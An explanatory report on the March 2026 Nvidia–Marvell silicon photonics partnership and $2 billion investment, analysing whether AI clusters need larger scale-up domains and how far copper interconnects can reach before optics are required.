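# The Nvidia–Marvell collaboration on silicon photonics and optical interconnects (March 2026)

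## What Nvidia and Marvell announced

On 31 March 2026, the American chip companies Nvidia and Marvell Technology announced a strategic partnership and a $2 billion investment by Nvidia in Marvell. Nvidia is the leading supplier of the processors that train and run large AI models. Marvell designs chips that move data within and between data centres, as well as custom AI processors for large cloud companies. Part of the partnership concerns silicon photonics, which uses ordinary chip manufacturing methods to make optical components on silicon wafers. These components let computers exchange data as light in glass fibre instead of as electrical signals in copper wire.

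The companies committed to very little on photonics in writing. In the joint press release, Marvell (2026) and Nvidia wrote that they "will also collaborate on silicon photonics technology". They later added that they would work together to advance networking for AI, "including advanced optical interconnect solutions and silicon photonics technology". An optical interconnect carries data between chips or machines as light. The headline and most of the text are about the use of Marvell's custom chips in Nvidia's systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not mention optics in his statement for the release, while Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, listed it among Marvell's strengths.

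### The networks inside an AI cluster

An AI cluster consists of many accelerators (chips built for AI computation) and the networks that connect them. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. The industry uses "XPU" for any kind of accelerator, but in Marvell's business it means a custom accelerator designed for a single customer. Marvell helped develop Amazon's Trainium chips, for example, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia invests $2 billion in Marvell to deepen NVLink Fusion partnership*.

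Two chips exchange data over a link, which has one or more lanes, each carrying a single serial stream of data. The fastest lanes now shipping in volume run at 200 gigabits per second, so a link of 1.6 terabits per second needs eight of them. Suppliers of optical parts usually give speeds in bits, while makers of processors and memory often give them in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so 1.6 terabits per second is the same as 200 gigabytes per second.

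Connecting every accelerator directly to every other is impractical in large systems, since 72 accelerators would need 2,556 connections. Engineers instead connect them through switches, which are chips with many ports that receive data on one link and forward it on another. Each accelerator can then reach all the others with links only to the switches.

Large clusters have two networks of this kind. The scale-up network is very fast and connects a group of accelerators, called a scale-up domain, so closely that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's scale-up technology is NVLink. The scale-out network joins many scale-up domains into a cluster. It reaches further than the scale-up network but gives each accelerator much less bandwidth.

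At the Computex trade show in June 2026, Murphy said scale-up links span 2.5 to 7 metres and the longer links within a data centre span up to 500 metres, according to ServeTheHome's *Marvell Computex 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026). The longer links already use light, but scale-up links are still mostly copper, so using silicon photonics there would be a larger change than another generation of optical parts for the scale-out network.

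### The three parts of the partnership

Most of the press release is about NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's programme for connecting other companies' chips to NVLink and to its rack systems. Marvell is to provide custom XPUs and compatible scale-up networking. Nvidia is to provide Vera central processors, ConnectX network cards, BlueField data processing units, NVLink, Spectrum-X switches and the rack-scale systems. A cloud company could then design its own accelerator with Marvell and run it inside an otherwise Nvidia-built system.

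Marvell had already announced on 19 May 2025 that it would provide custom chips with Nvidia. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Makes Equity Investment In Marvell Technology, Deepens NVLink Fusion Partnership* reports that Harlan Sur, an analyst at JPMorgan, called that earlier arrangement "limited in scope" and the 2026 deal "a material escalation", partly because it added an equity investment and extended the work to silicon photonics and telecom networks. Photonics was therefore part of what changed in March 2026, though it took up little of the announcement's text.

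The telecom part is called AI-RAN. A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations, and the two companies want the same hardware to run both radio processing and AI applications. Murphy told investors that Marvell would adapt its Octeon base-station processors to work directly with Nvidia's GPUs. AI-RAN has little to do with optical links between accelerators.

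Murphy gave the fullest account of the optical part of the partnership on Marvell's earnings call of 27 May 2026. In Benzinga's *Full Transcript*, Murphy lists optics first among three "core pillars", ahead of NVLink Fusion and AI-RAN. Murphy said Marvell "has long been a key supplier of DSPs, TIAs and drivers" and that the companies were now extending that relationship to silicon photonics, which Murphy expected to be "a key enabler of scale up networking".

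The parts on Murphy's list are all electronic. Data enters an optical link as an electrical signal, and a driver amplifies the signal enough to operate the modulator, which writes the data onto a beam of light. At the other end, a photodetector converts the light into a very weak current. A transimpedance amplifier (TIA) converts this current into a usable voltage, and a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up and recovers the data. Marvell was already selling Nvidia the electronics for both ends of the link. Silicon photonics covers the optical components, including the modulator and the photodetector, so the extension Murphy described would bring Marvell into a part of the link that its existing sales to Nvidia did not cover.

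On the call, Murphy tied silicon photonics specifically to the scale-up network. In the press release, the companies had used "scale-up" only for the NVLink Fusion hardware and had written of optics for AI networking in general. Murphy's statement is the best available evidence that they intend the photonics for the scale-up network, though it comes from one of the two parties, speaking to investors. Two weeks earlier, in the letter to stockholders that opens Marvell's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Murphy had described the partnership as connecting Marvell's custom silicon and networking to Nvidia's ecosystem, and had mentioned optical interconnect only as something of growing importance. The change of order may mean nothing, but it suggests some caution about reading the deal as mainly an optical one.

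### The $2 billion investment

Marvell reported the investment to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on the day of the announcement. According to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), Nvidia had already bought 2,000,000 shares of convertible preferred stock for $2 billion in cash. A committee of Marvell's board had created this class of stock the day before. Each preferred share has a stated value of $1,000 and converts into common stock at an initial price of about $91.84 per share, which gives Nvidia at most 21,778,000 common shares. That is about 2.4 per cent of the 915 million diluted shares that Marvell's chief financial officer forecast in May for the quarter then under way.

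The preferred stock is much like common stock. Nvidia receives the same dividends as other stockholders, as if it had already converted its shares, and votes alongside them on most matters. It cannot vote in the election of directors or require Marvell to buy the shares back. Nvidia can convert the shares to common stock at any time, subject to any waiting period under US antitrust law. These terms give Nvidia a financial interest in Marvell's success but very little formal control over the company.

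Accounts of the investment's purpose differ. *NVidia invests $ 2 billion in Marvell Technology in silicon photonics partnership* (2026), from the photonics news site Optics.org, repeats the press release's sentence on photonics and then adds, "With that objective, NVidia has invested $2 billion in Marvell." The press release's own sentence about the investment begins with "In addition" and gives no objective. Reuters' *Nvidia bets $2 billion on Marvell as rising AI adoption fuels competition* (2026) links the money to a different part of the partnership, the effort to make Marvell's custom chips easier to use with Nvidia's networking equipment and central processors. At Computex, Murphy described the investment as part of an expanded relationship covering optics, photonics and NVLink Fusion, according to DataCentreNews UK's *Marvell targets AI connectivity bottleneck with NVIDIA boost* (2026).

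Marvell did not commit the cash to any particular use in its SEC filing either. The sum is large for the company. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia’s $2 billion investment in Marvell*, a blog analysis, compares it with the $2.64 billion of cash and equivalents that Marvell held at the end of the previous quarter. Marvell has many other uses for its cash, including about $1 billion of advance payments to suppliers that its chief financial officer forecast in May for the fiscal year, to be funded from the balance sheet and operating cash flow. Some of Nvidia's money may well pay for photonics, but nothing public reserves it for that, so the $2 billion is more accurately described as an investment in Marvell as a whole.

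### The undisclosed terms

The deal is also commonly read as joint development. *NVIDIA’s US$2B Marvell Deal*, by the market research firm TrendForce, described the two companies as "set to jointly develop silicon photonics". The companies' own word was "collaborate", which Marvell used again in a short video summary of the deal. Joint development normally means that engineers from both sides design something together, under a contract that settles who pays and who owns the result. Collaboration can mean that too, but it can also mean that Marvell builds optical parts to Nvidia's specifications, or only that the two companies test whether Marvell's optical parts work with NVLink. TrendForce may turn out to be right, but so far neither company has published anything that would confirm joint development.

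The press release does not mention a specific photonic product, so outsiders cannot tell whether the work concerns Nvidia's switches, its GPUs, Marvell's custom XPUs or some combination. It also gives no date for a prototype or volume production. On the May call, Murphy said both teams were "off to the races", but in the prepared remarks he gave no schedule or revenue figure for the photonics work with Nvidia.

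The companies also did not explain how they would divide the photonics work. They listed the products each would supply for NVLink Fusion but gave no such list for photonics. The omission matters because both companies have their own optical technology, and either could plausibly supply the modulators, the electronics or the finished assembly. It is also unclear who would own any inventions. Marvell can sell the same technology to Nvidia's competitors if it keeps the rights to what it develops, but Nvidia may be able to prevent that if it owns or shares those rights.

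Exclusivity is the only undisclosed term for which there is any indirect evidence, and that evidence suggests a loose arrangement. "We are the Switzerland of the industry," Murphy said at Computex, and on the May call he said that Marvell would support scale-up technologies that compete with NVLink. Nvidia also has other optical partners. It had earlier invested $2 billion in each of two laser makers, Lumentum and Coherent. Marvell announced a deal to combine with Lumentum on 2 November 2026. TrendForce notes that Nvidia's partnerships with the two laser makers included access to future manufacturing capacity. Nvidia and Marvell announced no purchase commitment or reserved capacity, which makes it harder to judge how much Nvidia is counting on Marvell's photonics.

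The SEC filing does not fill these gaps. Marvell attached the press release and the legal terms of the preferred stock, but not the share purchase agreement or any agreement on photonics. It also made no entry under the Form 8-K item for material contracts outside a company's ordinary business. A detailed contract may still exist, because a company may regard such a contract as ordinary business or as too small to be material. The public basis for the photonics plan is therefore a press release that Marvell "furnished" to the SEC rather than "filed", which reduces the company's legal liability for the contents. Both companies also warned in the release that their expectations for the partnership might not come true.

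### The case for optical scale-up

With so few terms public, the importance of the collaboration depends largely on whether and how soon scale-up networks will need optics. Huang's position is more cautious than some of the coverage. On stage with Murphy at Computex, he said the industry should use copper "as much as we can for as long as we can", and then use optics to extend the scale-up network further. Both executives have copper and optical products to sell, so their agreement that a transition to optics is coming does not settle whether it will happen.

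The argument for optical scale-up holds only if three premises are true. Larger groups of tightly linked accelerators must be useful enough to justify building them. Copper must be unable to connect groups of that size at the speeds they require. Optical links must be able to connect them at a power, reliability and cost that AI cluster operators will accept.

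## Why AI clusters use larger scale-up domains

The largest AI models do not fit in the memory of one accelerator. Operators split each model across several accelerators, which must exchange intermediate results many times for every word the model produces. A larger scale-up domain keeps more of this exchange on the fast network. The benefit depends on how much time the accelerators would otherwise lose to communication.

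The usual example of a large domain is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. Copper cables connect the GPUs to nine trays of NVLink switches, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. Nvidia lists the rack's total NVLink bandwidth as 130 terabytes per second, or about 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU. The per-GPU figure counts both directions, so a GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second while it receives another 900. Nvidia lists the same total bandwidth for the rack's successor, the GB300 NVL72.

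Data has to go through a network card to reach a GPU in another rack. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists a card that carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, and newer cards carry 100 gigabytes per second each way. Bandwidth therefore falls by a factor of 9 to 18 at the edge of the domain. In a conventional server with Blackwell GPUs, the domain contains only eight GPUs.

### Tensor parallelism and the all-reduce

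A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates the token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both parts mostly multiply their inputs by large matrices of learned numbers, called the model's weights.

Tensor parallelism cuts these matrices into slices and gives each accelerator one slice of every layer. Each accelerator can compute only a partial result from its slice, so the accelerators have to add their results together to get the correct output. They do this in an operation called an all-reduce, and each accelerator needs the sum before it can start on the next half of the layer.

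Suppose that N accelerators each hold S bytes of partial results. In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator divides its data into N equal blocks and sends blocks only to the next accelerator in the ring. For the first N − 1 steps, it adds each block it receives to its own copy and passes the sum on, after which it holds one block of the finished total. The finished blocks then circulate for another N − 1 steps until every accelerator has all of them. Since each step moves S/N bytes, each accelerator sends

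2(N − 1)/N × S bytes.

For 1 gigabyte and 72 accelerators, this comes to 1.97 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 2.2 milliseconds at 900 gigabytes per second and about 20 milliseconds at 100. If the accelerators have no other work in the meantime, they sit idle for about 18 milliseconds longer on the slower network.

The number of bytes each accelerator sends hardly depends on the size of the group. With eight accelerators, each would send 1.75 gigabytes, and in a larger group each would still send less than 2. The number of steps does grow, from 14 with eight accelerators to 142 with 72, and each step has a fixed delay. At a microsecond per step, the delays add only 0.14 milliseconds to the 2.2 in this example, but they matter a great deal for small messages. Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026), in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, consider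 a model with 5 trillion parameters (weights) spread over 512 accelerators. Generating one token for one user takes 128 all-reduces across all 512, each with a payload of only 4 kibibytes. At 900 gigabytes per second, 4 kibibytes take about 5 nanoseconds to send, so delays account for nearly all of the time. Software can use algorithms with fewer steps than a ring for such messages, but extra bandwidth barely speeds them up.

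Accelerators also lose time waiting for each other. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, recorded about 300,000 exchanges while training four language models on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. In a domain of eight GPUs, waiting for the slowest GPU could take up nearly 40 per cent of tensor-parallel communication time. They traced 78 per cent of the waiting to small differences in how long identical matrix multiplications took on different GPUs, so faster links cannot shorten it. The slowest GPU changed from one exchange to the next, which rules out a single faulty chip as the cause.

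### Expert parallelism and the all-to-all

Most of the largest open models are now mixture-of-experts models. These replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. Each token therefore needs only some of the model's weights, but all the weights still have to be in memory somewhere.

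Expert parallelism places different experts on different accelerators. In each layer, the accelerators send every token to the accelerators that hold its experts (the dispatch) and then return the experts' results (the combine). Each of these exchanges is called an all-to-all because any accelerator may need to send data to any other. DeepSeek R1 needs about 120 of these exchanges each time it runs through its layers.

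If an accelerator spreads S bytes evenly over a group of N, itself included, it sends (N − 1)/N × S bytes, half as much as in a ring all-reduce of S bytes. Spreading a gigabyte over 72 accelerators takes about 1.1 milliseconds at 900 gigabytes per second and about 9.9 milliseconds at 100 gigabytes per second. A dispatch and a combine of the same size together send as many bytes as one all-reduce.

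Real exchanges are smaller. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, gives the sizes for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which sends each token to six of 384 experts. The dispatch sends 5,328 bytes per token to each destination, and the combine returns 10,240. If a GPU has 128 tokens to process and the experts for each token are on six other GPUs, the two exchanges move about 12 megabytes. That takes 13 microseconds over NVLink at full speed and 120 through a network card at 100 gigabytes per second. On 64 GPUs of an NVL72, Li and colleagues measured 103 microseconds for the whole expert layer, including the computation, which is less than the network card would need for the communication alone.

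They also measured the benefit of wider groups, which is greatest at intermediate batch sizes. Each GPU holds 48 of the layer's experts in a group of eight GPUs, but only six in a group of 64, so it has fewer weights to read from memory and more memory left for users' data. At 128 tokens per GPU, going from eight to 64 GPUs cut the layer's time from 182 to 103 microseconds. At one token per GPU there was no gain (35 microseconds against 37), because a GPU then reads the weights of about six experts however many it holds. Very large batches also gain little, because computation takes most of the time and each GPU does the same amount of it whatever the group size.

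### Measurements up to 72 GPUs

A service that generates text can trade speed for lower cost. If it processes many users' requests together, each GPU produces more tokens per second in total, but each user receives them more slowly. A fair comparison of two systems therefore holds the speed per user constant.

In *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (May 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the 72-GPU rack with eight-GPU servers joined by Ethernet at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU. Both systems have Blackwell GPUs, and Nvidia's engineers supplied the software configurations for each.

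| Tokens per second for each user | NVL72, tokens per second per GPU | 8-GPU servers, tokens per second per GPU | Ratio | NVL72, cost per million tokens | 8-GPU servers, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | $0.044 | $0.044 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 | $0.066 | $0.078 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | $0.149 | $0.576 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
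| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | $3.30 | $2.81 |

The pattern fits what Li and colleagues found for single layers. In the middle of the range, the rack spread the experts over 32 GPUs, while the servers used groups of eight to avoid sending expert traffic over Ethernet. At 250 tokens per second, both systems used groups of eight, so the larger domain brought no benefit and the rack was more expensive, at 13 per cent more per GPU-hour.

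The peak ratio of 4.39 is uncertain because it is interpolated, and the nearest results listed for the rack, at 91 and 164 tokens per second per user, are far apart on a steep curve. The measured difference is smaller. At 164 tokens per second per user, the rack produced 1,149 tokens per second per GPU, about twice the 577 that the servers produced at a slower 151.

None of the listed points for the rack used an expert group of more than 32 GPUs. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Diego, found a similar limit in *FastAFD*. On a GB200 NVL72, they ran three mixture-of-experts models of 229 to 397 billion parameters with groups of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs. In every test, the best size was 16 or 32 rather than 64, and it produced 22 to 114 per cent more tokens per GPU than a group of four. They aimed for the highest throughput rather than a given speed for each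 user. The largest open models are several times bigger than the ones they ran, so the best group size for those may well be larger.

Fu and colleagues also tried running attention on some GPUs and experts on others. In one of nine tests, this arrangement was still improving when it reached the maximum of 72 GPUs, but it outperformed ordinary expert parallelism by only 2 per cent at that point.

A large domain may not be worth the cost for small models. In SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar*, which covers a 230-billion-parameter model, the eight-GPU server was slightly cheaper per token than a GB300 NVL72 at all three speeds listed.

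Nvidia has published a measurement of how leaving the scale-up domain affects training speed. While training *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), its engineers found that their software could assign one expert group to GPUs in different racks, which forced the traffic onto the slower InfiniBand network. After they changed the software to keep each group within one rack, throughput for the whole job rose by 20 per cent. The figure is Nvidia's own, but the hardware stayed the same, so hardware differences cannot explain the gain.

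### Simulations of larger domains

Copper already connects the 72 GPUs of an NVL72, so the case for optical scale-up depends on the benefits of larger domains. Such domains exist, including one announced by Huawei that connects 384 accelerators optically. But most of the evidence on their benefits comes from simulation, and companies with optical products to sell produced some of the most favourable results.

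*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson et al., 2025), a paper from the photonic chip maker Lightmatter, simulates training a 4.7-trillion-parameter model on 32,768 GPUs. It compares electrical domains of 144 GPUs, with 14.4 terabits per second per GPU, to optical domains of 512 GPUs, with 32 terabits per second per GPU. Training took 1.6 times as long with the electrical domains when the model had 32 large experts per layer, and 2.7 times as long when it had 256 small ones.

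These ratios reflect bandwidth as well as domain size, because the optical GPUs had more than twice the bandwidth. When Bernadskiy and colleagues gave both versions domains of 512 GPUs, the electrical one still took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Dividing the first set of ratios by the second leaves a factor of about 1.1 to 2.1 for domain size. They divided the work among the GPUs the same way in both versions, so they did not test whether a layout designed for 144 GPUs would have narrowed the gap.

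Thürmer and colleagues, most of whom work at the optical switching company Salience Labs and two of whom work at Nvidia, simulated a domain of 576 accelerators. They report up to 65 per cent more tokens per second for each user when optical switches replace electronic ones. The simulation compared domains of the same size, so it did not test whether such a large domain is useful.

Devraj and colleagues at Cornell University come closest to asking how large a domain should be. Their simulation divides a fixed amount of switch capacity among the GPUs, so each added GPU leaves less bandwidth for the others and gives them one more GPU to wait for. With a total of 518 terabytes per second, the best domain had 56 GPUs, but it would have had 96 if the simulation had ignored the waiting. Going from 72 to 144 GPUs increased communication time, and doubling each GPU's bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 terabytes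 per second reduced it by the same amount.

The result suggests that larger domains have drawbacks, but it probably understates their value for the models that need them most. The simulations used Llama-3 70B, which has only 70 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts layers, and the main simulation split it into tensor-parallel groups of just four GPUs.

### Hiding or avoiding communication

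Better software may make the network matter less, because a GPU can start computing on the tokens that have already arrived while the rest are on their way. Li and colleagues compared their method with a program that overlaps communication and computation in this way. On eight GPUs, the overlapping program was up to 35 per cent faster at 4,096 tokens per GPU, but it was slower at small batches because there was too little computation to hide the communication time.

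Operators have also run wide expert groups without a large scale-up domain. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026), DeepSeek's service spreads a model's experts over 144 of Nvidia's older H800 GPUs. Yuan and Long estimate a cost of $0.26 per million tokens for a cluster of 96 GPUs in twelve servers, against about $21 for a single eight-GPU server at a usable speed. They argue for a rival kind of chip, and the size of the gap depends on thousands of people using the cluster at once. Still, most of the saving comes from sharing the model among many users, which the slower network between servers also allows.

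Another way to reduce traffic is to copy experts. In a simulation in *RoofLang* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent placed copies of selected experts on each of two eight-GPU servers, so that tokens no longer had to cross between them. This raised throughput by 50 per cent for a million-token prompt but used extra memory. The example partly supports both sides, because a single 16-GPU domain would have kept the same traffic off the slow network without the copies.

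Some developers have found that splitting a model less works better. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports turning off expert parallelism because it slowed training. The long training texts already gave each GPU enough work per expert. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports a similar result for tensor parallelism. Running Mixtral 8x7B on four older A100 GPUs instead of two raised throughput by only 33 per cent, so each token cost about 50 per cent more. The paper tested each configuration only once, but it sensibly recommends using the smallest group of GPUs that fits the model and meets the required speed, then adding copies of the model to serve more users.

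### Long contexts, reasoning and agents

The usual argument for larger scale-up domains is that AI workloads are changing in ways that favour them. On Marvell's May earnings call, Murphy said that scale-up domains will become "significantly larger" and that AI agents will increase traffic further, because one user request may lead an agent to query models many times, according to Benzinga's transcript. Marvell sells the parts that such networks need, so the argument needs independent support.

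Long contexts are the weakest part of the case for larger scale-up domains. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache, so long documents and conversations take up a lot of memory and can require more accelerators. Fu and colleagues found limited evidence of this. For one of their models, the best expert group size grew from 16 GPUs at contexts of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens to 32 at 16,000.

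Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend at much longer contexts. They simulated groups of 8 and 64 GPUs at contexts of 64,000 and one million tokens. As the context grew, attention took up more of the time and each GPU could serve fewer users at once, leaving less expert traffic for a larger domain to speed up. Memory needs also depend heavily on model design. At one million tokens, the KV cache for one request takes 46.5 gibibytes in GLM-5.3 but only 4.3 gibibytes in DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger model.

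Reasoning models are a better argument for larger scale-up domains. They generate many tokens before they give an answer, and users have to wait for all of them, so operators have a reason to offer higher speeds. That requires smaller batches, which leave less computation to hide communication behind. For DeepSeek R1, higher speeds move the service from 25 or 50 tokens per second towards the range where the NVL72 had its largest advantage. The advantage disappears if speeds rise too far. At 200 tokens per second for each user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.41 per million tokens on an eight-GPU B300 server and $2.10 on the GB300 NVL72, which has GPUs of the same generation.

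The range of speeds at which a larger domain saves money can be narrow, as it is for coding agents. SemiAnalysis replayed real coding-agent sessions on the GB300 rack and on servers with the older B200 GPU for its *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. At 72 tokens per second for each user, the rack cost $0.008 per million tokens and the servers $0.059, a sevenfold difference. At 109 tokens per second the servers were cheaper, at $0.082 against $0.098, and they kept a smaller lead at 147. SemiAnalysis warns that it counts only some of the chips in certain configurations, and the GPUs are not identical, so the sevenfold figure may be too high. Still, an operator who sells agents at around 70 tokens per second would have a strong reason to buy the larger domain, while one who promises 110 might do better with eight-GPU servers.

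## How far copper can carry the signal

Copper cables have become shorter with almost every increase in lane speed. A domain larger than the NVL72's 72 GPUs needs longer cables, because more accelerators take up more space. Whether copper can connect such a domain therefore depends on lane speed and on how closely engineers can pack the machines.

### Why faster signals fade sooner

An electrical signal loses energy in the metal of a wire and in the insulation around it. Because of the skin effect, a rapidly alternating current flows mostly near the surface of the metal, in a layer that gets thinner as the frequency rises. In copper, the layer is about 2 micrometres deep at 1 gigahertz (GHz) and 0.3 micrometres at 53 GHz. A thinner layer has more resistance, so the loss in the metal grows roughly with the square root of frequency, or by about 41 per cent each time the frequency doubles. The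 insulation turns a little of the signal into heat on every cycle, so the loss there grows roughly in proportion to frequency.

Engineers measure loss in decibels. After a loss of 10 decibels, a tenth of the power is left, and after 20 decibels, a hundredth. A cable twice as long loses twice as many decibels. If a receiver tolerates a fixed loss, doubling the frequency therefore shortens the longest usable cable by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

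Engineers can keep the frequency down by sending more bits in each symbol, or step of the signal. Older links used two voltage levels to carry one bit per symbol, while current links use four levels to carry two, a method called PAM4 (four-level pulse amplitude modulation). A lane rated at 200 gigabits per second sends 212.5, including bits for coding and error correction, which is 106.25 billion symbols per second. The fastest possible pattern alternates between high and low, so each cycle takes two symbols and the frequency is about 53 GHz. *Adopted IEEE P802.3dj Objectives* (2024), from the IEEE 802.3 Ethernet standards committee, uses the same frequency. Its target for backplane links allows a loss of up to 40 decibels between chips, and at that limit the receiver gets one ten-thousandth of the power.

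PAM4 is more prone to errors from noise because its four levels are only a third as far apart as two levels in the same voltage range. According to a 2021 retrospective by IEEE 802.3, Ethernet went from 25 to 50 gigabits per second per lane by switching from two levels to four, which kept the frequency at about 13 GHz. But the switch lowered the permitted loss from 35 to 30 decibels and the target cable length from 5 metres to 3.

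### Reach at each lane speed

The table gives the reach of passive cables, which contain no electronics. The figures up to 200 gigabits per second come from *Ethernet’s Response to the AI Industry* by Kent Lusted (2026), who chairs the IEEE group studying lanes of 400 gigabits per second. NVLink is not Ethernet, but its signals lose power in copper in the same way. The last column assumes racks 2 to 2.3 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide, the example sizes in *Proposed Copper Cable Objective for 400G per lane* (Kochuparambil and Weaver, 2026).

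| Lane speed (gigabits per second) | Reach of passive copper | Approximate span |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 m | Almost any two points in neighbouring racks |
| 100 | 2 m | Most of the height of one rack |
| 200 | 1 to 2 m | The middle of a rack to its top or bottom |
| 400 | Target of at least 1 m; one forecast of tens of centimetres | The same as at 200, or only a tray and its nearest neighbours |

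The range at 200 gigabits per second arises because the equipment at each end uses up part of the permitted loss. Astera Labs' *The 1.2-Meter Challenge* explains that signals also weaken in the circuit boards and that designers keep a margin for manufacturing variation, temperature and ageing. Most other estimates are near the bottom of the range. Kohli's *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) puts the reach just below 1 metre, and *Architectural Trends in Optical Interconnects for the AI Scale-Up Fabric* (2026), by Mohammad Alavirad, a research architect at the server maker Dell, puts it at about 1 metre. Kohli argues for optics, but even Astera Labs, which sells chips for copper links, gives only 1.2 metres.

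The figure for 400 gigabits per second is much less certain. The study group's objectives, which IEEE 802.3 (2026) approved on 10 June, include a reach of at least 1 metre, but nobody has yet shown that a standard cable can achieve it. Kochuparambil and Weaver, of the network equipment makers Cisco and Arista, proposed the target mainly because racks are not shrinking and a shorter cable would be less useful. A month later, Lusted's table still had question marks for both the reach and the number of voltage levels. With PAM4, the frequency would double to about 106 GHz. Six or eight levels would lower the frequency, but the levels would be even closer together. The forecast of tens of centimetres comes from Bernadskiy and colleagues at Lightmatter, which sells optics. The speakers at an industry workshop covered by Converge Digest were more hopeful, but they agreed that this doubling would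 be the hardest so far.

Designers have little room to avoid the problem by adding more lanes at the old speed, because lanes leave a chip at its edges. In the GPU design that Bernadskiy and colleagues describe, memory takes up two of the four sides. Lusted and Nowell (2026), in *400 Gbps per lane PHYs and Interfaces*, give this shortage of space as a reason for faster lanes and cite a forecast that the market will need 400 gigabits per second from 2027.

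### The copper spine of the NVL72

The NVL72 shows how much copper can connect within about a metre. Each of its 72 GPUs has a port to each of the rack's 18 switch chips. A port has two lanes of 200 gigabits per second, and each lane needs one pair of wires to send and another to receive. That makes 72 × 18 × 4 = 5,184 pairs, which matches the number of passive cables that LightCounting, a market research firm, reports. Huang put their total length at 2 miles in a 2024 keynote that SemiAnalysis quotes, so the average cable is about 62 centimetres long.

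Placing the switch trays in the middle of the rack keeps the cables short. A rack drawing from the chip conference Hot Chips (2025) shows ten compute trays at the top, nine switch trays in the middle and eight more compute trays below. Since every GPU needs a connection to every switch, the longest run goes from the top compute tray to the lowest switch tray. Trays of standard height are 4.4 centimetres apart, so that run covers about 80 centimetres vertically. If the switches were at one end of the rack, it would cover about 116 centimetres, which is more than most estimates allow for passive copper at this speed.

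Packing the GPUs together also concentrates their power use and heat. Bernadskiy and colleagues give the rack's power budget as 120 kilowatts, which Nvidia handles with liquid cooling and a 1,400-amp copper bar. Spreading the same GPUs over more racks would make cooling easier but lengthen the cables. A single rack is not an absolute limit, since Nvidia has listed a version with the 72 GPUs in two racks.

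Nvidia's other option is to pack more into each rack. *GTC 2025 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reports that Nvidia showed a 600-kilowatt design at its 2025 GTC conference and planned such racks for about 2027. In its Kyber rack, a large circuit board called a midplane replaces the cables between GPUs and switches. ServeTheHome notes that this lets copper connect more chips in the same rack. Bernadskiy and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced switches for 144 GPU packages in 2027, twice the number in an NVL72. Copper can therefore serve larger domains than it does now, but only in data centres that can supply five times as much power to one rack and remove the heat.

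The number of wires is a separate problem. Doubling the number of GPUs doubles the number of copper pairs if each GPU keeps the same bandwidth. If each GPU's bandwidth also doubles, the number of pairs quadruples, to 20,736 by Alavirad's calculation. For 512 GPUs with still more bandwidth each, Alavirad calculates 131,072 pairs. Fibre is thinner and lighter than copper, though it would not by itself reduce the number of connections. In Alavirad's comparison, the copper connector takes up 8.5 square millimetres per pair, while two optical connectors take up 3.8 and 1.3 per fibre.

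### Passive and active cables

Passive copper is hard to beat over the distances it can cover. In an April 2026 article that longform.social reposted, Gilad Shainer, Nvidia's senior vice president of networking, said that its power use is "nearly zero" and that "It's hard to break copper cables". Shainer added that low power use matters most to operators whose electricity supply limits how much computing they can install. Alavirad expects optics to enter scale-up networks but calls copper cheap and highly reliable, and describes the reliability of traditional pluggable optics as poor by comparison.

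Designers can extend the reach of passive copper a little by keeping the signal out of the circuit board, where it weakens quickly. Co-packaged copper does this with thin cables that run beside the board. Marvell is promoting the method for scale-up networks and says it needs no amplifiers.

Active cables reach further because they contain chips. In an active copper cable (ACC), these are redrivers, analogue amplifiers that restore the frequencies the wire weakens most. Redrivers also amplify noise, which limits how far they can extend the reach. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, Marvell gives a reach of 2 to 2.5 metres, Semtech's *Addressing the Copper Reach Challenge* gives 3 metres and Alavirad gives 3 to 4 metres. Marvell and Semtech sell such chips, but Kohli, who argues that optics are essential, also accepts 3 metres.

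Active copper cables use little power. Marvell says a cable that carries 1.6 terabits per second uses 2.5 watts. The NVL72's spine carries about 518 terabits per second in each direction, the equivalent of 324 such cables, so active copper would add about 0.8 kilowatts to the rack's power use. In 2024, Huang estimated that a spine with optical transceivers would use 20 kilowatts.

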